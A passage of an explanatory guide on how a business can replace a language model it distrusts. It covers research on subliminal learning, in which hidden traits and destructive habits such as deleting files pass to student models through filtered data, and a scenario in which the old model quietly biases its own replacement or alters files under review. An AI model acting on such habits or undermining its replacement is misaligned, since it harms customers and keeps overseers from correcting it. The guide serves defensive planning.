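Some customization still works after a move, though the harness experiments gave different results on how much. The similar ability of rival models probably matters more. In an emergency, the successor only has to be good enough to use, even if it is worse than the old system. If a rival with a plain prompt handles 80% of the shop's cases correctly and passes the rest to a person, the shop can switch today and tune the prompt next week. Switching helps less if the rival has the same fault, which could happen if its developer trained it on similar data or on the old model's outputs.

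Coding agents can also do much of the migration, but the agent most familiar with the code may run on the model being replaced. If the shop doesn't trust that model to answer customers, it shouldn't let it build the replacement. The old model would be choosing which safety rules to keep, writing the new prompt and perhaps selecting the tests. A reviewer could easily overlook a missing check, because nothing in the new code would look wrong.

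The old model could bias the move without any bad intent. It might write prompts that suit itself, and as a judge it might favor answers like its own. It is safer to divide the work like this:

| Job | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| List the prompts, tools and access keys | An agent from another provider, checked against usage records |
| Explain puzzling parts of the code | The old model can answer questions, but somebody has to check the answers |
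| Write the new prompt and harness | An engineer, or an agent from another provider |
| Choose and label the test cases | People |
| Approve the release | People |

Before this work starts, the shop should revoke the old agent's access keys and stop its scheduled jobs. Otherwise, the agent could still change the files that everyone else is reviewing. Another provider's agent may need longer to understand the code, but the delay matters little if the concern about the old model is serious.

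### A successor that inherits the fault

A move can also carry the fault to the new model. An old prompt may contain an instruction that encourages the bad behavior, and a copied adapter contains whatever the fine-tuning taught. Distillation passes on the mistakes in the old model's answers. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a less obvious route.

Researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce unrelated data, such as number sequences. They filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a student model on the data, and the student acquired the trait. Misalignment could pass to a student in the same way. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

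*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the main finding. Each student started from the same model as its teacher and trained on 10,000 of the teacher's outputs. When the teacher's instructions favored Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a control student.

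The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher was biased toward. Still, inspecting the data would not have revealed much. A simple classifier that tried to separate a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance.

For agents, the trait can be a dangerous habit. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a Llama teacher to delete files and accounts. They had it carry out safe tasks, discarded every record that mentioned deletion, and trained a student on the rest. They then gave the student tasks in which deletion was possible but unnecessary:

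| Test | Untrained model | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a destructive action first | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Destroyed something during a task of several steps | 6.4% | 33.9% |

The first result varied from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs. Part of the increase was a general effect of distillation that did not depend on the teacher's habit. That effect disappeared once agents could investigate before acting, but the inherited habit remained. An AI auditor that checked the training examples also failed to prevent the transfer.

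It isn't clear how much a different base model protects the student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says the effect is most consistent between models with the same origin, but cites newer work in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered many subjects. When Dang and colleagues paired a Llama teacher with a Qwen student, the student's average rate of destructive choices was again above its baseline. Much of the evidence, including all the experiments in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), comes from matching models.

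A successor from another family is therefore probably safer, though it may still have the fault. An upgrade within the same family may be riskier than it looks, because some developers build the new model by training the old one further.

### Distilling or retraining when the old model is suspect

Distillation copies the old model's behavior closely. This is useful when a team trusts the old model, but otherwise it risks passing unwanted behavior to the new one. A team that has human-written labels therefore has little reason to distil from a model it distrusts.

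If the labels are missing, staff can write new replies to serve as labels. At six minutes each, 500 replies take 50 hours, or $1,500 at $30 an hour, which is small compared with the other costs of a swap. Staff should write them without seeing the old model's drafts, because a draft that someone only approved may still have the model's quirks.

Having the old model produce only short labels instead of full replies may not be a reliable safeguard. In the number experiments, one-digit numbers passed on the teacher's preference more strongly than three-digit ones, although Van der Weijden and colleagues had expected the opposite.

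If a team has no choice but to distil the old model, it should pick a student from another family and test it for the particular fault, using cases like those of Dang and colleagues. For example, if the shop's old agent gave refunds too readily, the test should include complaints where a refund is possible but asking the customer a question would be better. Training a second student on a trusted model's answers to the same questions would help show whether the fault came from the old model.

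Before reusing an adapter on a new base model, the team should check where the fault came from. If the fault lies in the old base model and the adapter was trained only on replies written by people, the adapter may be worth testing on the new one. If the fault first appeared after fine-tuning, the team should discard the adapter and examine the training examples before using them again.

### Preparing a second model

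A shop that discovers its agent leaking customer data has to stop it within minutes, so it needs a replacement model that already works. The replacement should come from another developer and run on another host, with its own tuned prompt and harness settings. The shop should run its full test set on both models whenever it changes the application, because a fallback that last passed a year ago may no longer work.

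Sending the second model about 5% of real conversations would reveal problems that the tests miss. This adds little to the running cost, because the main model no longer handles those conversations. Most of the expense is engineering, about $24,000 in the earlier example, which the shop pays before it knows whether it will ever need the fallback. In a regulated field, the second model should also have its approvals in advance, because a coding agent can do little to speed up certification, which had the longest estimate in the Pentagon's case.

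The shop can then rehearse the swap, as companies already do for server failures. Replacement drills for language models don't seem to have a published record yet, but a useful one could be simple:

1. Block the main model in a copy of the live system, along with any prompts, logs and files its provider stores.
2. Switch to the second model and record how long it takes to restore service.
3. List everything that still tries to call the old model.
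4. Run the test cases and correct what fails.
5. Repeat the exercise with no model at all.

The last step tests how much the shop depends on AI in general. If staff can handle only 300 of the day's 2,000 conversations, the shop has to decide in advance which to handle first, such as payment problems and urgent complaints. Staff should also practise with the second model so they know its typical mistakes before they have to rely on it.

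### What procurement rules cover

Procurement rules can make it easier to leave a supplier. The US Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-22, from April 2025, tells federal agencies to protect themselves against vendor lock-in when they buy AI, including through contract terms on data and model portability. But the memo excludes national security systems, so it did not cover the Pentagon's classified use of Claude.

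The EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services a right to switch providers since September 2025. As adopted, it requires customers to give no more than two months' notice and normally gives the provider 30 days to complete the transition. Customers can export their data and digital assets, and from 12 January 2027 providers may no longer charge for switching. Providers can withhold material that contains their own trade secrets. A customer of a closed model could therefore probably export its training examples, prompts and logs, but not the weights of its fine-tune.

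Neither set of rules guarantees that exported prompts and agents will work on another model. A buyer who needs that assurance could require a successful trial move to a second model as a condition of the contract.
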